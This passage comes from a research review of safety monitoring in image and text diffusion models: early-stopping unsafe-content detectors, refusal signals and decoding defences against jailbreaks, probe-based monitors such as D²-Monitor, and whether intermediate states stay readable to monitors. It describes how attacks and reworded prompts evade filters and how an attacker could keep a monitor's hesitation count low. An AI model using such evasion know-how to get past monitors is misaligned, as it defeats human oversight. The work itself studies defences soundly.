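| DiffusionGemma, MetaMathQA | 63% | 15% | 22% | 79% |
| DiffusionGemma, Orca-Math | 52% | 21% | 27% | 70% |
| DiffusionGemma, NuminaMath | 28% | 36% | 36% | 38% |
| LLaDA-2, MetaMathQA | 38% | 60% | 2% | 43% |
| LLaDA-2, Orca-Math | 38% | 60% | 1% | 40% |

LLaDA-2's final accuracy was only slightly above the share of correct answers locked in by the midpoint, so few wrong answers can have been corrected after that unless many correct ones were also lost. The model wrote in blocks of 32 tokens with the answer at the start, so much of its reasoning probably came after the answer had become permanent. DiffusionGemma's accuracy rose more on two of the datasets, but the gain could have come entirely from runs with no locked-in answer.

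Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair wrong answers by returning to an intermediate draft, reopening part of the area around the answer and continuing from there. They made eight attempts per problem, varying the draft and the number of tokens reopened. On test sets with equal numbers of correct and wrong lock-ins, their best-case results imply that at least one attempt succeeded for 25–46% of the wrong ones. Many wrong answers could therefore still be corrected this way after locking in, but most stayed wrong in all eight attempts.

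### The comparison with image layout

Image layout also becomes harder to revise as generation proceeds, and by the middle of the run, Tinaz and colleagues' edits could no longer reliably move an object. The surrounding picture may keep the object in place, much as existing reasoning keeps an answer from changing, although a stronger edit might still have moved it.

The closest image equivalent of reopening the whole response is adding noise to the whole picture. When Sclocchi and colleagues did this, heavy noise could change the object's class, while light noise changed only details. In both text and images, a decision can survive a small reset but change after a larger one.

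Permanent tokens can't be the only reason that decisions become hard to change, because the same thing happens in image models, which have no committed tokens. DiffusionGemma's lock-ins are further evidence, since its sampler could have replaced the wrong answers but didn't.

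## The case for detecting unsafe images during generation

A detector that stops an image partway through needs the outcome to be readable, even if a new prompt could still change it.

Image services usually check for unsafe content with a prompt filter before generation and an image filter on the finished picture. Prompt filters take little compute, but the same prompt can produce a safe picture with one seed and an unsafe one with another. People can also reword a prompt to get past the filter. An image filter avoids both problems, but it runs only after the service has spent the compute for the whole generation. Developers of detectors that work during generation want most of the image filter's accuracy for a fraction of that compute.

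### How the procedure works

1. The image model runs its first few denoising steps as usual.
2. The program copies some information from the run, such as the predicted noise, the internal activity or a rough picture decoded from the current state.
3. A small classifier converts this into a score for unsafe content.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program ends the run and returns no image. Otherwise the run continues unchanged.

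The main detection systems differ in what data they take from the diffusion model. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced In-Generation Detection, which feeds the model's predicted noise into a five-layer network.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) describes Wukong, a detector that uses activity from late in the U-Net. Wukong starts with words for seven unsafe categories, such as "violence". It finds image regions that match each category by reusing the U-Net's attention weights, which normally connect the prompt's words to regions of the image. A small trained network then scores each category.

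FlowGuard (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) turns the noisy latent z into a rough picture with a linear formula, Wz + b, instead of the model's full decoder. The smallest version has only 12 parameters, enough to compute red, green and blue from four latent channels. FlowGuard then filters out fine patterns, which are mostly noise at this stage, and passes the result to an image classifier.

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) decode the clean prediction into a picture during training and score it with two existing image checkers, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. A small probe learns to reproduce the combined score directly from the latent. The system steers the image away from unsafe content instead of stopping the run. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the score to decide how strongly to steer.

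| System | Image models | When it reads | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Generation Detection | Mainly Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Step 5 of 50 | The prompt |
| Wukong | Mainly SDXL | Step 10 of, typically, 50 | The finished image |
| FlowGuard | Nine models | Step 20 of 50 | The finished image |
| Han and Lee's probe | Stable Diffusion v1.5, v2.0 and v3.0 | Every 5 of 50 steps, or every 4 of 28 | The predicted image at that step |

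### What the accuracy figures measure

The last column matters more than the differences in design. Yang, Shi and colleagues define the task as predicting whether the image will be unsafe, but they label each example by the source of its prompt. They count prompts from I2P, a collection of problematic prompts written by real users, as unsafe, and captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, as safe.

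I2P prompts often produce safe images. When Liu and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, only 32% of the images were unsafe, although 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. *InGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) reports that pornographic prompts from I2P led to flagged images only 3–16% of the time in five current models. A detector that flagged every I2P prompt would score perfectly on prompt labels but block many harmless images.

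The two sources also differ in style. I2P prompts come from a gallery of AI art, whereas COCO captions are plain descriptions, so a classifier could partly be separating art prompts from photo captions. Testing wouldn't reveal this because the test set combines the same two sources.

The table below gives the main results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

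| System and test | Accuracy | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Generation Detection, ordinary prompts | 91.0% | 0.955 | 26% when it catches 95% of unsafe prompts |
| In-Generation Detection, prompts reworded to evade filters | 93.9% | 0.981 | 7% when it catches 95% |
| Wukong, its own test set | 94.5% | 0.955 | Not reported |
| Wukong, I2P | 85.8% | 0.877 | Not reported |
| FlowGuard, five models used in training | 86–91% | Not reported | About 8% on Stable Diffusion 3, calculated from its precision and recall |
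| FlowGuard, four new models | 74–89% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Han and Lee's probe | Not reported | 0.96 | Not reported; it misses 4% |

The false-alarm figures for In-Generation Detection are unstable. On sexual prompts from I2P, the false-alarm rate was 26% in one sample of 100 and 6% in another of 200. With 100 prompts, the five lowest scores determine the threshold for catching 95% of them, so a few unusual prompts can change the result considerably.

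Wukong's labels are more useful for judging whether a detector can predict that an image will be unsafe. Liu and colleagues made ten images for each of 7,640 prompts and had GPT-4o-mini label each image, with OpenAI's moderation model as a second check. They checked about 10% by hand. Yang, Pan and colleagues had people label FlowGuard's entire test set.

Han and Lee's figures compare the probe's score with the full checker's score for the same intermediate picture. The 4% miss rate therefore shows that the probe is a good substitute for the checker, but not that either can predict early in a run how the finished image will look.

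### Comparison with prompt filters and image filters

Accuracy figures overstate In-Generation Detection's advantage over prompt filters. On ordinary prompts, it was 91% accurate, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. The gap was smaller in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, at 0.955 compared with 0.889. Accuracy does depend on the threshold, and a three-layer version of Yang, Shi and colleagues' classifier was only 50% accurate despite an AUROC of 0.965. On 500 openly toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan, the moderation service was more accurate than In-Generation Detection, at 95% compared with 90%.

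Wukong's comparison is more convincing, because it uses AUROC and image labels. Wukong scored 0.88–0.95 across three datasets, while the best prompt filter scored 0.78–0.84. On prompts reworded to evade filters, Wukong scored 0.83–0.92 and no prompt filter exceeded 0.66. However, the only language models among the prompt filters were fairly old or small, such as GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might recognise more of the reworded prompts.

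Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compared detectors more fairly by setting each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary safe prompts. On five image models, In-Generation Detection caught 76–91% of unsafe prompts and Wukong caught 76–87%, while three prompt filters caught 25–43%. Their own detector caught 92–96%. It measures how the network's activity differs between the prompt and an empty prompt at steps 5, 10 and 15.

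These labels again apply to the prompts, and the team deliberately counts a harmful request as unsafe even if the image is harmless. The detectors also did worse on safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. False-alarm rates were about 16% for In-Generation Detection, 18–20% for Wukong and 5–8% for the team's own method, even after each had trained on 200 such examples.

None of the four main systems has been compared directly with a good filter applied to finished images. The abstract of the Wukong paper describes Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that they didn't compare the two. Yang, Pan and colleagues tested image classifiers, but on FlowGuard's noisy pictures from step 20. One classifier flagged every picture as unsafe, which is little evidence of how it would perform on finished images.

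*InGuard* comes closest to providing this comparison. Its detector examines the clean prediction about halfway through the run and, according to the paper, performs nearly as well as an image filter. The complete system made 98–99% of outputs safe, but it also screens prompts and alters risky ones before generation, so that result isn't due to the detector alone.

### How much time stopping saves

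Stopping a 50-step generation at step 5 avoids 90% of the denoising steps, stopping at step 10 avoids 80%, and stopping at step 20 avoids 60%. The percentage of time saved is usually a little lower, because loading the prompt and running the classifier also take time.

Liu and colleagues report 1.9 seconds for a run that Wukong stops at step 10, compared with over 10 seconds for full generation and an image filter. Their component timings give 7.9 seconds for a 50-step run without the filter:

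0.401 + 50 × (0.117 + 0.023) + 0.457 ≈ 7.9 seconds

On these figures, early stopping saves about 76% of the generation time. Li, Wu and colleagues measured savings of 61–72% from stopping after step 15.

FlowGuard's headline time reduction, from 8.1 seconds to 0.2, applies only to the step that decodes a latent into a picture. The standard decoder's 8.1 seconds is unusually long, since Liu and colleagues measured 0.46 seconds for decoding an SDXL image. Yang, Shi and colleagues didn't measure how much time In-Generation Detection saves.

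These savings apply only to runs the detector stops. If 1% of requests are unsafe and the detector stops all of them at step 10, the service avoids just 0.8% of its denoising steps. A final filter can also prevent users from seeing unsafe images. The case for early detection is therefore stronger for a service that receives many unsafe requests or doesn't want to create the images at all.

### Does the timing evidence support the chosen step?

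Yang, Shi and colleagues trained a detector at every fifth step:

| Step of 50 | Accuracy | False alarms when it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 26% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 35% |
| 15 | 80.8% | 54% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 42% |
| 25 | 84.0% | 42% |
| 30 | 85.0% | 36% |
| 35 | 87.6% | 30% |
| 40 | 88.2% | 26% |
| 45 | 89.8% | 25% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 21% |

The dip in accuracy suggests that the detector relies on two kinds of information, since a detector that was forecasting the picture should generally improve as the picture emerged. Early on, the predicted noise may mostly reveal the prompt, whose influence fades during generation, as Yi and colleagues found. Later, the evidence comes from the picture itself. Step 5 may therefore be a good time to classify the prompt but not to judge the image.

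Wukong's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the first step and peaked within the first ten steps. The best prompt filter scored higher than 0.7, so the prompt alone could explain the first-step result. The later peak is stronger evidence that the activity contains information about the image. Comparing safe and unsafe images from the same prompt would show how much of that information comes from the seed, and Liu and colleagues' dataset contains suitable pairs.

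FlowGuard, by contrast, kept improving to the end. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the last. The results for the nine models at step 20 average 0.85. Flagging every image gives an F1 of about 0.67 when half the images are unsafe, so 0.75 isn't much better.

The difference between Wukong and FlowGuard fits Yamamoto and colleagues' finding that internal activity contained details of the final image before the clean prediction showed them. The best step for detection therefore depends on what the detector reads. Step 10 may suit a detector that uses internal activity but be too early for one that needs a recognisable picture.

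Liu and colleagues use a prompt-switching experiment to argue for checking images early in generation. They gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for a bloody scene in the first step only, then a harmless prompt about a dog, and the finished image still contained what looked like blood. This is a single example, and some of what survived may have been just the colour red. It also shows that some content was hard to change, but doesn't show that the content could be predicted early.

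The broader timing results support early detection only for some models. With the same sampler, Yi and colleagues found that the prompt has most of its effect in the first ten steps in Stable Diffusion v1.5, but almost no effect by then in PixArt-alpha. The amount of noise at a given step can also differ. At step 20 of 50, a flow model has a signal fraction of 0.31 if its steps are evenly spaced, but only 0.05 with a time shift of 3. A detector that covers many models would work better with a noise level chosen for each model than with one step number for all.

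### Unsafe content that forms late

Nudity usually covers a large area of a picture, while violence may depend on a single weapon or wound, and a hateful symbol could occupy a few dozen pixels on a sleeve. These kinds of content may therefore become detectable at different points during generation. None of the four systems has a separate accuracy curve for each kind of content or a dedicated test for small symbols.

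Li, Wu and colleagues report early results for nudity and violence separately. Using step 5 alone, their detector caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts. Combining all three steps raised those rates to 96.5% and 92.5%. If violence became detectable much later than nudity, adding the other steps should have narrowed the gap, but it widened slightly, from 3.2 to 4.0 percentage points. Violence therefore seems harder to detect in general, at least from prompts, and not just slower to appear.

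Small symbols are a greater concern. Sammani and colleagues could often still add accessories to SDXL images long after the step at which Wukong decides. The network's activity might reveal an accessory earlier in an unaltered run. But Yamamoto and colleagues found that details such as clothing became much easier to read later in the run. A detector at step 10 could therefore recognise a crowd in uniform but miss the symbol that makes the picture hateful.

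FlowGuard checks the image later in generation, but it discards detail. For a picture 1,024 pixels wide, it checks a rough version 128 pixels wide, so a symbol 40 pixels across shrinks to five. A noise filter then removes some of the remaining fine detail. The filter improved FlowGuard's overall accuracy, but accuracy on small symbols could still have fallen.

Unsafe content can also enter after an early check. Han and Lee started 200 images with harmless prompts, then switched to unsafe prompts and disturbed the latent to make unsafe output more likely. Without protection, 72% of the images were unsafe when the attack came halfway through generation, and 65% when it came 70% of the way through. Checks at steps 5, 10 and 20 would all have finished by then. This attack requires access to the model's internal state, which users of a hosted service wouldn't normally have.

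Repeated probing and steering reduced those figures to 33% and 48%. For an attack 30% of the way through, the figure was 28%. Content that appears late is harder to correct because fewer steps remain, but a detector that only has to stop the run doesn't need those steps. It could check once early for obvious cases and again near the end for details, although the second check would save little time.

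More frequent checks also slow generation. On ordinary unsafe prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.5, Han and Lee's system produced unsafe images 17% of the time when it checked every step and 21% when it checked every fifth step. Checking every step took 4.35 seconds per image, compared with 2.05 seconds for every fifth step. With a check every sixth step, the share of unsafe images rose to 34%, which Han and Lee attribute to unsafe content that develops between checks. Moving from every fifth step to every sixth removes only one of nine checks, so the timing of the checks may matter as much as their number.

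## The case for watching the first steps of text generation

For text, the most important decision for a safety monitor to catch is whether the model refuses a harmful request or complies with it. A refusal and a compliant answer differ in almost every word. In the earlier calculation for masked text, a choice that affects so many tokens usually settles near the start of generation, so there is some reason to expect an early signal.

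### When refusal words appear

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, gave LLaDA and Dream harmful requests from the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench benchmarks, with and without an attack built for diffusion models. Most of the safe answers used some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", including 85–97% of LLaDA's, depending on the test set.

The researchers could track refusal by watching for a few words. "Sorry" and "can't" were most often the model's top guess within the first 8% of steps and roughly the first 2–8% of positions.

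In a decoder that fills the opening first, the effects of early steps and early positions are hard to separate. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) separated them by varying the order in which tokens were revealed. They took harmful answers written by the base version of LLaDA, which has no safety training, and revealed them one token at a time. At each step they compared the base model's prediction for the next token with that of a safety-trained version. The predictions differed strongly at first but soon became similar, whether the tokens were revealed from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Safety training therefore has most of its effect in the first steps under all three orders, but because the visible text was always harmful, the result mainly shows how little the training does once such text is in place.

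### Committing one refusal word at different steps

To find out how long the choice stays open, Wang, Shi and colleagues intervened at a single step, which they varied from the 1st to the 64th, on a mixed set of 100 prompts. If "sorry" or "can't" was the top guess for any blank position at that step, they committed it there; otherwise they left the run alone.

In the base models, an early commitment lowered the share of unsafe answers, but most of the benefit was gone after step 8. In the instruction-tuned models, the benefit faded by about steps 16 to 32.

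The fading has two possible causes. A late refusal word may no longer change the answer, or the experimenters may have intervened at fewer late steps, because they did so only when a refusal word was the model's top guess. An earlier experiment in *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second problem by putting "Sorry" in the first position of LLaDA's answer whatever the model was predicting, at one of six steps between 1 and 32 of 64. Earlier insertions still worked better, and an early one reduced successful attacks by about 23 percentage points more than one in the middle of the run. So the choice between refusing and complying does seem to become harder to change as generation proceeds.

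The position of the refusal also matters. Wang, Shi and colleagues placed a full refusal sentence on the canvas before the first step. This lowered the base LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers from 86% to 8% when the sentence came at the start of the answer, but only to 42% when it came three quarters of the way through. Conversely, forcing a safety-trained model to comply early makes it less safe.

### Refusal signals in unsafe answers

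These interventions show that an early refusal can change the outcome. A monitor has to work with whatever signals the model produces by itself, and here the results are less encouraging. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared safe and unsafe answers from ordinary runs, looking at the first 16 positions:

| Answers | Refusal signal appeared | Refusal word committed | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
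| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

A signal "appeared" if a refusal word was ever the top guess at one of these positions. Persistence is the longest run of consecutive steps, before the position was filled, in which the combined probability of refusal words exceeded a small threshold (about 0.6% in LLaDA and 0.2% in Dream).

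A monitor that treated the first refusal signal as a refusal would pass nearly every unsafe answer. Early signs of compliance can mislead too. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that compliant words in LLaDA-1.5's early steps often give way to a refusal later.

Persistence looks more useful, since it was about three times as long in LLaDA's safe answers as in its unsafe ones. But these are averages, and we can't say how many runs a cut-off would sort correctly without knowing how much individual runs vary. A cut-off halfway between LLaDA's two averages would also mean waiting about 14 steps, by which point a single refusal word has lost its effect in the base model and is losing it in the instruction-tuned one. A monitor could still stop the run then, but it would be less likely to turn the answer into a refusal.

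A bigger problem is that harmless requests, such as a question about gardening, shouldn't produce a lasting refusal signal either, so a monitor can't raise an alarm just because the signal is missing. A refusal signal that appears and then disappears is a more promising warning sign, provided that harmless requests rarely produce one.

Nobody has established that the words used as warning signs don't also appear early in harmless answers, and the word list gives some reason to suspect that they do. Wang, Shi and colleagues chose words that, early in the response to harmful prompts, were much more likely in the safety-trained model than in the base model. They then removed words that were also likely in answers to harmless prompts, but those prompts were all programming tasks. LLaDA's list still includes "but", "information" and "provide", which could easily appear at the start of a harmless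 answer about gardening. Some of the signals in the 98% may be ordinary words like these.

### Committing refusals that last

If unsafe answers often begin with a refusal that fades, a decoder could try to save it. Wang, Shi and colleagues built a method called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), which changes only the decoding rule and needs no training. It adds up the probability of all refusal words at a position, m_ref, and does the same for ten words typical of compliant answers, m_cmp. During the first eight steps, it checks each blank among the first eight positions for three conditions:

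- m_ref is at least τ, the level that only 5% of measurements on harmless programming prompts exceed
- m_ref is at least m_cmp + 0.001
- a refusal word is among the ten most likely tokens

If all three conditions hold for three steps in a row, RAEC commits the most likely refusal word. It can do this at most twice per answer.

The three-step requirement guards against chance signals. Eight steps and eight positions give up to 64 measurements, so even a harmless programming prompt would exceed τ about three times on average if it behaved like the prompts used to set τ.

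The first six rows of the table give the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, and the last two give accuracy on ordinary tasks.

| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT, under attack | 8.6% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| JailbreakBench, under attack | 8% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
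| HarmBench | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| HarmBench, under attack | 40.5% | 34.0% | 26.5% | 12.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.7% | 54.4% | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| Sorting news by topic | 82.3% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.3% |

RAEC improved safety in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was LLaDA on StrongREJECT, where RAEC led to about one extra unsafe answer. Two people who read LLaDA's complete answers to JailbreakBench under attack saw a somewhat larger improvement than the automatic judge did, with unsafe answers falling from 14% to 7% and from 12% to 8%. Against a different attack, which adapts its requests to the model's replies, unsafe answers fell from 48% to 36%, but RAEC still let through three quarters of the attacks that had worked before.

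The measured drop in accuracy is at most half a percentage point, but mathematics problems and news articles are unlikely to trigger refusals. Refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous would be more worrying, and neither task tests for that.

The experiments also don't establish that RAEC works because of persistence. On JailbreakBench under attack, LLaDA gave unsafe answers 6% of the time with the three-step requirement and 7% when one step was enough, a difference of one answer in 100 prompts. When the researchers shortened the window from eight steps to two, the rate was 5%, compared with 8% without RAEC. A method that needs three consecutive steps could never act within two, so either the code differs from the description or differences of three points can arise for other reasons. Most of the gains on the smaller test sets are no larger than three points.

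The usual decoding rule, which keeps only the most confident guesses, may contribute to unsafe answers. Li, Nie and colleagues found that words of refusal and words of compliance can both be likely at the first steps, at different positions. The rule can then discard the refusal. Adding randomness to the choice of positions made LLaDA safer but its text less fluent.

### Training a model to signal harm

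Jeung and colleagues instead trained the model to produce a warning signal, using a method called A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense). A2D keeps the usual masked training except on harmful answers, where the model has to predict the end-of-text marker in every blank instead of the missing word. Because the share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to all, the model learns to do this at every stage of generation.

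The probability of the end marker then works as a built-in harm detector. If q is the model's estimate that the context is harmful, and p_gen(w) is the probability it would otherwise give to the word w, then roughly

p(w) = (1 − q) · p_gen(w)

and the end marker receives the rest:

p(end) = q + (1 − q) · p_gen(end)

The second term explains why Jeung and colleagues read the signal at the leftmost blank. If the right answer is just "okay", the end marker is likely at every later position, even when the request is harmless. Hardly any good answer has the marker at the first position, because the answer would then be empty, so p(end) there is close to q.

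Their early-rejection rule stops the run if this probability exceeds a threshold at the first denoising step. They tested it in LLaDA-1.5 on 520 openly harmful requests. They counted wrong refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about killing a computer process.

| Threshold | Speedup on harmful requests | XSTest prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6-fold | 1.6% |
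| 0.8 | 19.3-fold | somewhat more |

If a rejected run takes almost no time and all other runs take the same time, a 6-fold speedup means that the rule stopped about 83% of the harmful requests at the first step, and a 19.3-fold speedup means that it stopped about 95%.

This is an impressive result for one denoising step, but it is little evidence of when a decision forms. Unlike an image model, a masked model has no random seed that could already contain part of the outcome, so at the first step the network has only the prompt to work from. The first-step signal is therefore based on the prompt, much as the image detectors' earliest scores may have been. Reading it takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to run that step anyway, but a good prompt filter could in principle do the same job.

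A disguised request can also go undetected at the first step. In one example from Jeung and colleagues, a harmful request framed as a fantasy story produced little signal at first. The end marker's probability rose only after the model had begun to write harmful text, and the model then ended the answer. The same training produced this later signal, but a monitor that checked only the first step would have missed it.

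A2D lowered the average success rate of five kinds of attack on LLaDA from 60% to 7%, with little loss of general ability. Its effect on harmless requests varied by model. On 70 long prompts that only seemed harmful, the share LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while the share LLaDA-1.5 answered rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Dream answered only 14.3% of them before A2D and 12.9% after.

### Checking after the first block

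A monitor could instead wait until the model has generated some text. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, run a small classifier on the model's internal activity once the first 32 of 128 tokens are complete. If the classifier flags the answer as unsafe, the system blanks out those tokens and most of the prompt, then regenerates them while steering the model towards a refusal.

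When the check came a quarter of the way through generation, 59.3% of attacks on Dream still succeeded, compared with 76% when it came at the end. This supports early checking for a system that tries to repair unsafe answers, but it doesn't show that harm is easier to detect early. A system that only withholds unsafe answers would be just as safe if it checked at the end.

Lee and colleagues also found that in LLaDA, the internal signal of harmfulness was weak at the start of the first block and grew stronger as the block filled. This is compatible with the early refusal words, because a refusal can appear before the model has written anything, whereas harmful content becomes easier to recognise as the model writes it.

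A single check caught most, but not all, of what repeated checks caught. Checking LLaDA after every block instead of only the first lowered the attack success rate from 59.3% to 52.6%, but raised the extra computation from about 20% to 39%.

### Whether other decisions form as early

It may be unusually easy to tell when a model decides to refuse. Refusals have a stock opening that a monitor can look for, and refusal also seems to be simple inside the network. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a single direction in the internal activity governs refusal in ordinary chat models. There is no such stock opening when a model slips a security flaw into a program or slants its advice towards one product. The flaw might depend on only two or three tokens, which could be fixed at almost any point in the run.

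Other properties appear at different times in the same models. In Dream, refusal words appear within the first 8% of steps, but Zhou and colleagues found that its features for topic, sentiment and style emerged only in the last quarter. Answers to mathematics problems can become fixed early or late, depending on the decoding rule.

Even an answer that begins with an apology can go on to give harmful instructions, and the human judges in the RAEC tests counted such answers as unsafe. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found that the middle of an answer matters more for safety in LLaDA than the first words do. LLaDA generated text roughly from left to right in their tests, so most of the middle is still blank after the first steps.

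## The case for watching the whole process or the final text

A check after the first few steps can miss harm that develops later in the run. Reading every step or waiting for the finished text avoids this problem but gives up some or all of the early warning.

Waiting for the final text may add little delay. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a speed of 1,009 tokens a second for Mercury 2, a commercial text diffusion model. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about half a second, so a service could hold back the whole answer until a monitor has checked it.

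### A probe on every step

D²-Monitor is a safety monitor for text diffusion models. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested it on four models from the LLaDA family, using three collections of prompts labelled safe or unsafe. WildGuardMix includes many prompts written to evade safety filters, ToxicChat comes from real conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI-Moderation covers categories such as hate speech and self-harm.

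They first compared the whole run with its last step. They averaged the network's activity over all positions at each step, then trained one linear probe on the last step alone and another on the average of all steps. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes.

| Model | WildGuardMix, last step | WildGuardMix, all steps | ToxicChat, last step | ToxicChat, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
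| LLaDA-8B, base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| LLaDA-8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |

Using all steps improved scores by one to three points in seven of the eight comparisons. But on ToxicChat, the three smaller models' scores varied by about that much between training runs. For probes trained on WildGuardMix and tested on OpenAI-Moderation, using only the last step worked better in both models tested.

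The experiment didn't include a probe trained on an early step, so it is some evidence against looking only at the end of a run, but none against looking only at the beginning. *DynHD* (2026) similarly argues that evidence of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in text diffusion models is spread over the whole run, and that the confidence at the final step misses much of it.

### Hesitation and the second probe

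The linear probe gives each step a score, which is positive on one side of its decision boundary and negative on the other. Liu, Chen and colleagues call a step "hesitant" if its score d_s lies within a small distance τ of the boundary, and count these steps:

n = number of steps with |d_s| < τ

If τ is 0.5 and a five-step run scores 2.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, then n is 3. The team chose τ so that about half of the runs had at least one hesitant step.

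The probe's F1 was 10 to 14 points lower on runs with a hesitant step than on the others. The gap was about 30 points between the runs with the fewest hesitant steps and those with the most.

Part of this gap is expected, because any classifier makes more mistakes near its decision boundary. The model's uncertainty about its next tokens, measured by entropy or confidence, predicted the probe's errors less well. So hesitation is better evidence of a hard case for the probe than of the model wavering between refusing and complying. A refusal signal that appears and then fades, as in Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiments, is more direct evidence of wavering.

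D²-Monitor uses the count to decide which cases need a closer look:

1. The linear probe scores every step.
2. If n is no higher than a cut-off λ, the steps vote, and the majority verdict stands.
3. If n is higher, a larger probe reads the stretch from the first hesitant step to the last and gives the verdict.

The larger probe is a small neural network that the team trained only on runs with hesitant steps. For the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B on WildGuardMix, the monitor sent about a quarter of prompts to this probe, an estimate based on the average number of parameters used. About 81% of those prompts were adversarial, compared with 47% in the whole dataset. The monitor's F1 score was 89.5, about two points higher than with the linear probe alone.

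This design gives little early warning. In one version for ToxicChat, the cut-off was 24 hesitant steps out of 32, so no prompt could qualify for the second, larger probe before step 25. A lower cut-off would let prompts qualify sooner, and the F1 score changed by less than 0.8 points for cut-offs between 4 and 27. But the second probe would still have to wait for the last hesitant step unless its input were changed. Liu, Chen and colleagues also warn that an attacker could write prompts that keep hesitation low to avoid the second probe.

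### How much of DiffusionGemma's computation is readable

A monitor that follows the whole process could check the states between steps directly, without a probe, if people or other models can read them. Engels and colleagues examined how far this is possible in DiffusionGemma, using a measure that Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) introduced in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

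Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, with no readable state along the way. An ordinary language model must write a token before starting the next pass through its network, so its hidden chains are only about one pass long. DiffusionGemma carries both tokens and vectors from one denoising step to the next. If nobody can read those vectors, a hidden chain can run through every step.

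| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The figure in the middle row is based on the maximum of 48 steps. Most runs stop after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to roughly a third.

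Whether 28.6 or 1.1 is the better number depends on the vectors. As the first section described, discarding the identity of every candidate word below 3% probability did not measurably harm DiffusionGemma's performance. Keeping only the eight most likely words per position also worked. So on average, the model doesn't seem to need a hidden code spread over thousands of unlikely words. Engels and colleagues leave open whether it needs one on particular problems.

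A short list of words could still be a code, so the team also compared each word above the 3% threshold with the finished text, using responses to 800 real user prompts. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of these words matched or resembled the final word at the same position or one within ten places. Most of the intermediate states are therefore guesses about the final text.

The matching rule is loose, because commas and words like "the" will often appear within ten places by chance. The unmatched words may also be the ones that matter most to a monitor. The eight-word rule left many more words unmatched late in the run, when the model gave one word nearly all the probability and the other seven were mostly noise.

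### Monitoring the final text

Engels and colleagues then tested how much a monitor could learn from the finished reasoning and answer. In one kind of test, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question and checked whether the monitor could tell that the hint had influenced the model. In another, the monitor had to find a theorem that any correct solution would need. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 got similar scores.

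DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 in every test. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this difference would tend to lower DiffusionGemma's scores. The two models' similar scores are therefore somewhat more reassuring than they look.

The responses ran over many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes strictly from left to right, so much of its reasoning passed through finished text, as it does in an ordinary language model. A problem that the model solves within a single 256-token canvas could be harder to monitor, and future models may have larger canvases.

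The monitors had no access to the intermediate states, so the tests can't show whether watching the whole process would have been better. It might help when a token the model used is missing from the final text, such as the 3 that became "Gold". But a monitor that reads the likely words at every step would have far more text to process, making it slower and more expensive.

### Recognising a request or predicting a decision

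The most serious objection to D²-Monitor is that its labels describe the prompt rather than the response. If someone asks LLaDA how to make a weapon and LLaDA refuses, the correct label is still "unsafe". The network processes the prompt again at every denoising step, so a probe could succeed by recognising dangerous requests, without any information about what the model will write. The same objection applies to many of the detectors in the last two sections.

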